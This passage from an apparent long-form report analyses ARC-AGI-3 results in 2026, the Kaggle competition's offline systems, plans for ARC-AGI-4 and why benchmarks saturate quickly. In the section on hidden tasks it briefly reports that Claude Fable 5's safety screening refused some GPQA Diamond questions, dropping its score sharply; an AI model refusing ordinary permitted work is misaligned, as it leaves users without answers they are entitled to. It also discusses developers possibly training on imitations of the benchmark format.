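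The Standard harness still separates the models, with scores from 49.8% to 81.2%, and the best model has almost a fifth of the scale left to gain. But this remaining range is less interesting to measure than the one ARC Prize started with. GPT-6.2 Astra and Argon have shown that they can learn nearly all of the hidden games, so most of the points they lose with the Standard harness reflect how well they manage with only written notes. ARC Prize maintains that a future AGI should manage under those conditions as well, which is a reasonable demand of a general system, but Argon's 49.8% is far below the share of these games it can work out.

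The models' ranking also depends on the harness. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points on the Standard harness, but without an adapter score for Fable 5.2, there is no way to tell whether it is better at the games or at keeping notes.

### The 2026 competition

The Kaggle competition, in which systems run offline on modest hardware, was open from 25 March to 2 November. Faisal reports that 8,466 teams submitted 98,208 entries across its two tracks, compared with 1,455 teams in 2025. ARC Prize required participants to publish their solutions before they received an official private score.

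On ARC-AGI-2, four teams passed the 85% threshold on the private puzzles and shared a $150,000 bonus pool. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, and Tufa Labs came second. The previous year's winner had scored 24.03%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that this was the first time anyone had won an ARC-AGI grand prize.

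The two leaders swapped places on ARC-AGI-3. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, and Chen came second. No one won the $700,000 grand prize, which requires a score of 100%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*. The foundation awarded nearly $1 million in all, including about $450,000 to Chen for scores and papers.

Tufa's 72.56% is slightly above the 70.3% that GPT-6.2 Astra scored with the Standard harness. The two results come from different hidden sets, and Tufa built its system for this benchmark. The foundation excludes such systems from its official leaderboard. Still, it is hard to explain how a system that fits on one graphics processor did about as well as one of the strongest models unless the harness matters a great deal.

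The foundation gave first prize in the paper track to Fox and co-authors. Their method gives a model a complete record of what it has seen and done and lets it search that record with code. The Duke harness, which the foundation had used in the spring as evidence against harnesses, worked in much the same way. The award is consistent with that earlier criticism, since the foundation had always said that harness research was valuable even if it did not measure progress towards AGI.

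### How the offline systems worked

Tufa Labs had already won the competition's first milestone prize in June with a system called The Duck. According to ARC Prize, it ran a small open model, Qwen 3.6 with 27 billion parameters, which played by writing Python in a live session. The software loaded the game state into Python variables, and the model could inspect the screen as a picture or as text, run code on it and choose a move. To keep going indefinitely, The Duck threw away its oldest messages, as ARC Prize's official harness did. Unlike that harness, it had a live Python session that kept its variables, so the model could store information there that it would otherwise forget.

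The second- and third-placed systems in June were simpler. Both sent images of recent screens to Google's open model Gemma-4-31B and asked for a structured reply. In the second-placed system, by the contestant Reki, each reply described what had changed and gave the next one to four moves. Planning several moves at a time reduces the number of requests, which matters with under ten minutes per game. Reki's system also updated a written summary about every ten steps and stopped clicking on kinds of object that had never reacted.

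Tufa reported that hand-made tools made its model play worse, and that its gains came from better base models and from giving the model images. The third-placed system could generate several candidate moves and choose between them, but its best run did not use this feature. Its developer also found that results on the public games predicted leaderboard scores poorly, as the foundation intended when it gave the hidden games different rules.

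Frieder seems to draw the opposite lesson, that there is "no silver bullet" and that a high rank requires combining many components. On ARC-AGI-3, Frieder's agents use short batches of moves to test guesses about a game. They save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files, which remain available after the model's context window fills up and starts afresh. The files serve the same purpose as compaction in OpenAI's models. On ARC-AGI-2, several agents write and test programs for the same puzzle in separate workspaces, and another agent inspects their solutions and revises the answers.

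Frieder shrank the model to fit Kaggle's hardware and kept its processed history in memory between tool calls, so that it did not have to reread everything. A small helper model guesses the next words for the large model to check, which speeds up text generation. These components make a strong model usable, whereas the additions that failed in June mostly tried to do the model's reasoning for it, so the two findings conflict less than they first appear to.

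Frieder's system does not adjust its weights on the test games and stores everything it learns during play in its context and files. The leading teams in 2024 and 2025 relied instead on test-time training. Frieder's system scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard, which is a different measure from Tufa's winning private score.

Much smaller systems also improved on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. NVARC, the 2025 winner, had fine-tuned a model about fifty times that size. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents AlexNot, a program that uses no neural networks. It searches for the rule that describes a puzzle's examples most compactly, and scores 13.33% on the public evaluation puzzles at a cost of a few thousandths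 of a cent each. Wind's 2020 search program had scored 1.6% on the semi-private puzzles, but the two scores aren't directly comparable, because the sets differ and AlexNot's developers could see the public one. The stronger result is that AlexNot and NVARC combined reached 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard, so AlexNot can solve some puzzles that NVARC can't.

### The plan for ARC-AGI-4

The foundation aims to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, about a year after ARC-AGI-3. Faisal reports that it will target what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas as well as known ones.

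This follows from the foundation's argument, based on the results of 2026, that leading AI can now work exhaustively through an open problem once someone has stated it precisely. Its examples are OpenAI's proof for the forced Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. It thinks both proofs drew on the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests, such as planning and exploration.

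ARC Prize had already said in September that ARC-AGI-3 was limited because its games are predictable, with fixed rules and a definite way to win, while the real world is messier and more open-ended. At the time, it was considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.

Marking will probably be the hard part, because a computer can check a grid or a finished level but an invention has no answer key. If the foundation defines success precisely enough for a computer to check, the test may become the kind of formalised problem that AI already handles well. If it relies on judges, it gives up the easy marking that ARC has had since 2019. Faisal's account of the plan describes no format or scoring method, but Case and Danger have already sketched how they would extend AlexNot to the new test.

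## Why benchmarks fill up within a few years, and what designers have tried

ARC Prize needs a fourth version because the third filled up in under six months, faster than either of the first two. Other hard tests from the same period have also filled up or come close. The table shows the time from each test's release to the first published score of at least 85%, ARC Prize's grand-prize threshold for the puzzles.

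| Benchmark | Released | First score of 85% or more | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 87.5%, December 2024 | About five years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 85.0%, April 2026 | 13 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness | March 2026 | 99.9%, September 2026 | 162 days |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | March 2026 | Not yet (81.2% in November 2026) | Over 8 months so far |
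| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | Not yet (74.2% with tools in November 2026) | Over 22 months so far |
| FrontierMath | November 2024 | 94% by September 2026 | At most 22 months |

Humanity's Last Exam asks expert-level questions from many academic fields. The best model scored 8% when the benchmark was published (Phan et al., 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. The writer Benjamin Todd, who is more bullish on AI than most forecasters, says in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that he predicted a score of only 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026.

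ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years mainly because the kind of model that could solve it did not exist for most of that time, and language models scored near zero. OpenAI's o1 preview scored 18% in September 2024 and its o3 preview scored 87.5% three months later, although commercially available models took longer to reach that level. On ARC-AGI-2, the best commercial score rose from 16% to 85% in about nine months. On ARC-AGI-3, it rose from 7.8% to 99.9% in eight weeks, although the harness changed during that period.

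### Why a test is useful only briefly

Test designers often describe the link between ability and success with a logistic curve:

> chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

When ability rises at a steady pace, the odds of success (the chance of solving a task divided by the chance of failing it) grow by the same factor every month. Suppose all the tasks in a test are equally hard, the first model scores 1%, and its successors' odds double every month.

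| Month | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1% | 7.5% | 39% | 84% | 98% |

Ability improves by the same amount in each quarter, but the score rises by about 7 points in the first, 32 in the second, 45 in the third and 14 in the last. Someone watching only the score would think progress that year was slow, then fast, then slow again.

A test also ranks models poorly when they solve almost all or almost none of its tasks. The information one task gives about a model's ability is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the model's chance of solving it. This is 0.25 when models solve half the tasks and 0.015 when they solve 98.5%. Many models score 98.5% on the 100 hidden puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, so those puzzles now separate them about as well as six puzzles that they solved half the time. The launch scores on ARC-AGI-3, between 0.1% and 0.5%, were just as uninformative.

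Harder tasks don't solve this. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that leading models score between 0.1% and 10% on a new test. It cites Ofir Press, who created the coding test SWE-bench and suggests questions so hard that a model three times as good would still score zero. In the example above, a test that starts at 0.1% instead of 1% reaches every later score about 3.3 months later, but the climb from 10% to 90%, when the test is most useful, still takes 6.3 months. ARC-AGI-3 started at 0.5%, within the recommended range, and lasted 162 days.

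A wider spread of difficulty lengthens the useful period. If half the tasks were hard enough that models caught up with them ten months after the rest, the climb from 10% to 90% would take 14 months. But only part of the test is informative at any one time, so designers need more tasks for the same precision. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes how the easy questions in such a test stop distinguishing between models first, leaving fewer and fewer that still do.

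This may be why Humanity's Last Exam has lasted longer than ARC-AGI-3, even though models scored higher on it at first. Its questions come from many fields, and models don't learn all the fields at once. The odds for its best score have doubled about every four months, even with help from tools. The odds for the best score on the Standard harness of ARC-AGI-3 doubled about every three and a half weeks between March and November 2026.

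Results on each game also tend to be all or nothing, because a leading model that understands a game's rules usually plays it well. Many games probably depend on the same few abilities, such as remembering what happened earlier, so a model that gains one improves on many games at once.

Real progress is less steady than the curve. The best score on the Standard harness rose from 7.8% to 30.2% in two weeks in July. But the curve explains why designers so often see a test go from looking impossible to looking finished within a year.

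### What studies of many benchmarks found

The pattern predates ARC's recent history. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) gathered results for 3,765 language and computer vision benchmarks. They used a neural network to sort 1,079 curves of record scores by shape. In 460, the record rose steadily. In 378, it neared its final level early and then barely moved. In 241, it stayed flat for a long time before rising sharply, as it did for language models on ARC-AGI-1.

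The 378 tests with flat records are an upper limit on the number that saturated early. A flat record can also mean that researchers lost interest or ran out of ideas, and these cases can't be told apart from the shape of the curve. Neglect was very common, with only about half of the tests having results from three or more points in time.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation more directly, for 60 language benchmarks. They compare the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the error to be expected from a test of that size:

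> saturation index = e^(−(gap ÷ expected error)²)

The index is 1 if the top five models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows. It was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 benchmarks. In February 2026, Akhtar and colleagues listed ARC-AGI among the tests that had resisted saturation despite long exposure, and suggested that design by experts might help. On the scores ARC Prize listed in late November, the index is 1 for ARC-AGI-1, 0.96 for ARC-AGI-2 and 0.82 for ARC-AGI-3. The ARC-AGI-3 figure includes a score of 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, presumably with the Provider Adapter harness.

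These values depend on how much error the formula allows. To keep very large tests from dominating their results, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of a test's size, which treats ARC-AGI-2's 120 puzzles as about 11. If the full number of tasks is used instead, the index falls to 0.61 for ARC-AGI-2 and 0.24 for ARC-AGI-3. By this stricter calculation, the best models on ARC-AGI-3 can still be told apart, though only by two or three points.

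The formula also gives 0.98 for the four models that ARC Prize tested when it launched ARC-AGI-3, because scores near zero are as hard to tell apart as scores near 100%. Akhtar and colleagues call this "stagnation" and use "saturation" only for tests where the top models are also near the highest score that seems achievable.

A benchmark's age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation among the properties compared. The effect of age was modest. Models had saturated 43% of the benchmarks less than two years old and 55% of those more than five years old, and this trend alone was not statistically significant. Age also can't explain why models saturated each ARC version faster than the one before.

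### What filled the ARC tests

Models improved at almost everything during 2025 and 2026, which would eventually have saturated the ARC tests. Scores also rose steeply on Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, which don't use ARC's coloured grids. When Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) attributed the score to the model's strong logical reasoning. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, the model translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections by itself.

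General ability doesn't fully explain models' scores, however. In the autumn of 2026, Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% and 72.44%. ARC Prize's list doesn't give the harness for each score, and differences in harness could account for some of the gap on ARC-AGI-3. But the two models are nearly level on ARC-AGI-2's puzzles, so a gap of 70 points suggests that something more specific helped Claude Sonnet 5.5 with ARC-AGI-3's games.

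One possible reason is that developers train their models for the known format. The incentive to do so grew every year. The 2020 contest offered $20,000 and the 2026 one $2 million, and by the end of 2025 four leading companies were reporting ARC-AGI scores when they released models, according to ARC Prize. Training on generated tasks that resemble the benchmark's probably helped to saturate the first two versions. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, so it could have trained the model on similar generated games, though it hasn't explained the model's gain on that version.

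The best outside evidence comes from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, about the same as Fable 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game, built from common mechanics, before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on another that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning said training on that genre of game would be expected to produce this pattern.

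Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize answered that the familiar game may not test novelty, and that one bad result on an odd game could be an isolated failure. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games, though it scored far lower overall. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, but by less. Most likely, Opus 5 became better at unfamiliar games in general and improved even more at games like ARC's. The Witness results can't show how large each improvement was, and only Anthropic knows what was in the training data.

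Leakage of the hidden tasks can be ruled out as the main cause. The private sets never go to the companies' servers, yet offline systems did well on them. Faisal reported winning scores of 91.25% and 72.56%. Exposure to the public tasks may matter more. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports the startup Poetiq's observation that many models do significantly worse on ARC's semi-private puzzles than on its public ones.

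Better harnesses matter far more for the games than for the puzzles. From March to November 2026, the odds used above doubled nearly ten times for the best score on the Standard harness. Switching GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter harness doubled its odds more than five times. So the change of harness was worth over half as much as eight months of better models. This estimate is rough because it treats the ARC-AGI-3 score as a share of tasks solved, which is only approximately right.

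The scoring scale can also make a benchmark fill up sooner. ARC-AGI-3 caps the credit for each level just above the human baseline, so a future model that needed half as many actions as Astra would score no higher. The puzzle versions have a ceiling of 100% correct, well above the average person's score. Models passed the human average of 60% on ARC-AGI-2 around the end of 2025, and the benchmark continued to distinguish between them for most of a year. Reaching human level doesn't saturate a test by itself, as Akhtar and colleagues point out, but it does if the scale stops there.

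### Hidden tasks and the delay over Claude Fable 5

Designers' most common defence is to keep the test tasks secret. Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks with private test sets were no less saturated than public ones, but only 4 of their 60 benchmarks were private, so that comparison is weak evidence. ARC's record is better evidence, because all three versions filled up even though all their official scores come from hidden tasks. Secrecy keeps models from memorising the answers, which makes the scores meaningful, but it can't stop them from becoming good at the tasks.

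Keeping the test questions secret can also prevent a model from getting verified results, as happened in June 2026. Anthropic required everyone who used Claude Fable 5 to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, while ARC Prize requires the companies it tests not to keep this data. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests and said it would post results if it could get them without handing over the questions.

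The two sides evidently found a way to test the model, because ARC Prize's list now gives Fable 5 scores of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2. The entry is dated 9 June, which is probably the model's release date, and the list doesn't show when the model was tested. It still has no ARC-AGI-3 score for the model, although The Decoder wrote in July that ARC Prize put Anthropic's "Fable-class" models at around 20%. For a while, ARC Prize had no official result for one of the strongest models on sale, for reasons unrelated to the model's abilities.

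Other testers had a different problem with the same model, Fable 5. Anthropic's software screened each prompt and either refused the flagged ones or passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the testing firm Vals AI reported a score of 93.18% for Fable 5 when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions. Counting refusals as failures lowered the score to 55.56% and moved the model from second place to 94th. The best models now score close to the maximum on GPQA Diamond, so a company's safety settings can change a model's score much more than any difference in ability can.

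### Yearly versions and unfamiliar tasks

ARC Prize plans to release a new version about once a year. That schedule worked well for ARC-AGI-2, which arrived three months after the o3 preview and lasted 13 months, just long enough for ARC-AGI-3 to replace it. ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than half a year with the Provider Adapter harness. If ARC-AGI-4 arrives at the end of March 2027, ARC Prize will have gone almost seven months without a test that is hard for the best models using that harness.

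The schedule is difficult to speed up. The foundation began work on ARC-AGI-3 in early 2025, over a year before its release, so building the test took longer than systems took to saturate it. The foundation had to start before it knew how ARC-AGI-2 would fare. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* describes Chollet preparing the third version while the best systems were still scoring 1% to 2% on the second. Other benchmarks commonly have successive versions too. Language researchers replaced the GLUE test with SuperGLUE, and Ott and colleagues cite two versions of a test in which a system answers questions about pictures.

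For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation also made the hidden games unlike the public ones, after concluding that models had trained on imitations of the public puzzles. This didn't extend the benchmark's lifespan, but it probably made the scores more trustworthy, because a system that scores 99% on the hidden games must at least have handled rules that the public games don't contain. The protection is partial, because developers can still train on many kinds of invented games.

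### Larger tests and generated tasks

Akhtar and colleagues found less saturation in tests with more questions, and they recommend larger ones. Near the ceiling, though, distinguishing models takes a very large test. GPT-6.2 and GPT-6 scored 95.8% and 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2. If each model got its own fresh puzzles, a tester would need about 5,300 per model to be reasonably sure that such a gap isn't luck, and only 120 exist. Giving both models the same puzzles lowers the number somewhat. Lab42's old plan for 5,000 tasks was about the right size, but people would have had to write and check them all, only to get a precise ranking of models that can all do the tasks.

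Designers could have a program generate the tasks. That prevents leaks, because the tester can make new tasks for every run, but it also allows the unlimited practice that Chollet tried to rule out by making the original puzzles by hand. In the sample that Akhtar and colleagues studied, fully synthetic benchmarks had low saturation, but they were also new. Benchmarks built from templates resisted saturation about as well as the others.

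They are more hopeful about tests that change continuously, such as Dynabench, which keeps collecting new questions designed to defeat current models. They offer this as a judgement, not a measured result. Ning expects interactive games to follow the path of coding tests, where researchers moved from HumanEval, a fixed set that filled up quickly, to competitions that regularly add new problems. The competitions can continue indefinitely, but scores from different months aren't comparable unless someone checks that the problems are equally hard.

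Some of the advice also conflicts. Akhtar and colleagues give BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, as an example of breadth that resists saturation, although they left it out of their sample because its leaderboard was out of date. But *The Benchmark Ceiling* cites it as one of the suites that became less informative as models improved.

### Efficiency scores and open problems

The foundation expected action counts to keep separating AI from people, but Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline. Because scores are capped, they don't show how many fewer. Raw action counts would separate the top systems for longer than capped scores, but not forever, because every level has a shortest solution.

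Scores based on money or energy would leave much more room for improvement. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity equivalent of a person's brain activity during one game costs less than a tenth of a cent, while Astra's best run cost about $342 per game. The comparison is unfair to the model because it sets a retail price against raw energy, but even if the true gap is a thousand times smaller, a score based on energy would be far from its ceiling. However, outsiders can't measure the energy a commercial model uses, and prices, though public, change with a company's business decisions.

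Unsolved research problems avoid several of these troubles. They have no answer key to leak, and solving one is an achievement whether or not the model trained for it. But they make awkward benchmarks, because each can be used only once and nobody knows beforehand how hard it is. Models might solve none of the ten open problems in a test for two years, then solve six in a month. Such problems also measure something different from ARC, since OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved one when it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

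FrontierMath is a compromise, with hard problems whose answers are known, and it lasted at most 22 months. Rating systems that rank models by direct comparison, as in chess, have no top score, so they can't saturate in the usual sense. But these ratings show only which models are better than others, not how far any of them is from a person, unless people take part. Measuring that distance is the main purpose of the ARC series.

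### The dispute over moving the goalposts

Critics say that ARC Prize moves the goalposts, because whenever AI passes a version, the foundation announces a harder one and declares that general intelligence is still some way off. The ARC Prize Foundation partly accepts this, describing the gap between AI and people as "definitionally a moving target" that calls for new versions.

Chollet defends new versions with a criterion he set out in December 2024, that AGI will have arrived when nobody can make tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Under this criterion, no single benchmark is the goal. Each new version is another attempt to find such tasks, and if the designers find them, AGI has not arrived. At the launch of ARC-AGI-3, before Astra's result, the foundation said that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI.

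Some of the record supports Chollet. Before ARC-AGI-2 came out, he predicted that o3 would score below 30% on it, and the version OpenAI sold scored 3%. His tasks also had to be ones that members of the public could do, and he twice found such tasks after o3. A foundation that only wanted to deny AI's success could have picked any hard task, such as long multiplication without paper.

To prove that François Chollet or the ARC Prize Foundation changed the standard for AGI, critics would have to show that one of them named a result that would count as AGI and then withdrew it. The closest example is Chollet's speculation in 2019 about what else a machine that solved ARC could learn. But he meant a machine that starts from human-like priors, and today's models don't, because they are trained on much of the internet.

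Critics have a stronger case when they dispute that the tasks are "easy" for people. The foundation compares AI scores with 100%, but the average person scored roughly 60% on ARC-AGI-1, 53% to 75% on ARC-AGI-2 and 48% on ARC-AGI-3. AI outscored the average person on ARC-AGI-2 months before it reached 85%.

They could also argue that ARC-AGI-3 was hard for AI partly because of the testing conditions, since most of the remaining gap disappeared when ARC Prize's second harness let Astra keep its memory.

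Chollet's criterion for AGI is much easier to fail than to pass. One task that is easy for people but hard for AI shows that AGI hasn't arrived, but no number of failed attempts to design one proves that such tasks can't exist. A designer can always ask for another year to search. To make the criterion usable, the foundation would have to say in advance how long the search will last, how many outside designers will take part, and what share of ordinary people must solve a task for it to count as easy. It would also have to give people and models the same access to their own memories.

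Chollet's criterion will be harder to apply to ARC-AGI-4, whose planned subject is invention, because ordinary people don't find it easy to come up with new ideas on demand. If most testers fail its tasks, a low score for AI would show only that the tasks are hard, whereas the criterion concerns tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI. The foundation could settle this before the launch by publishing the average tester's score next to the models' scores, on the same scale.
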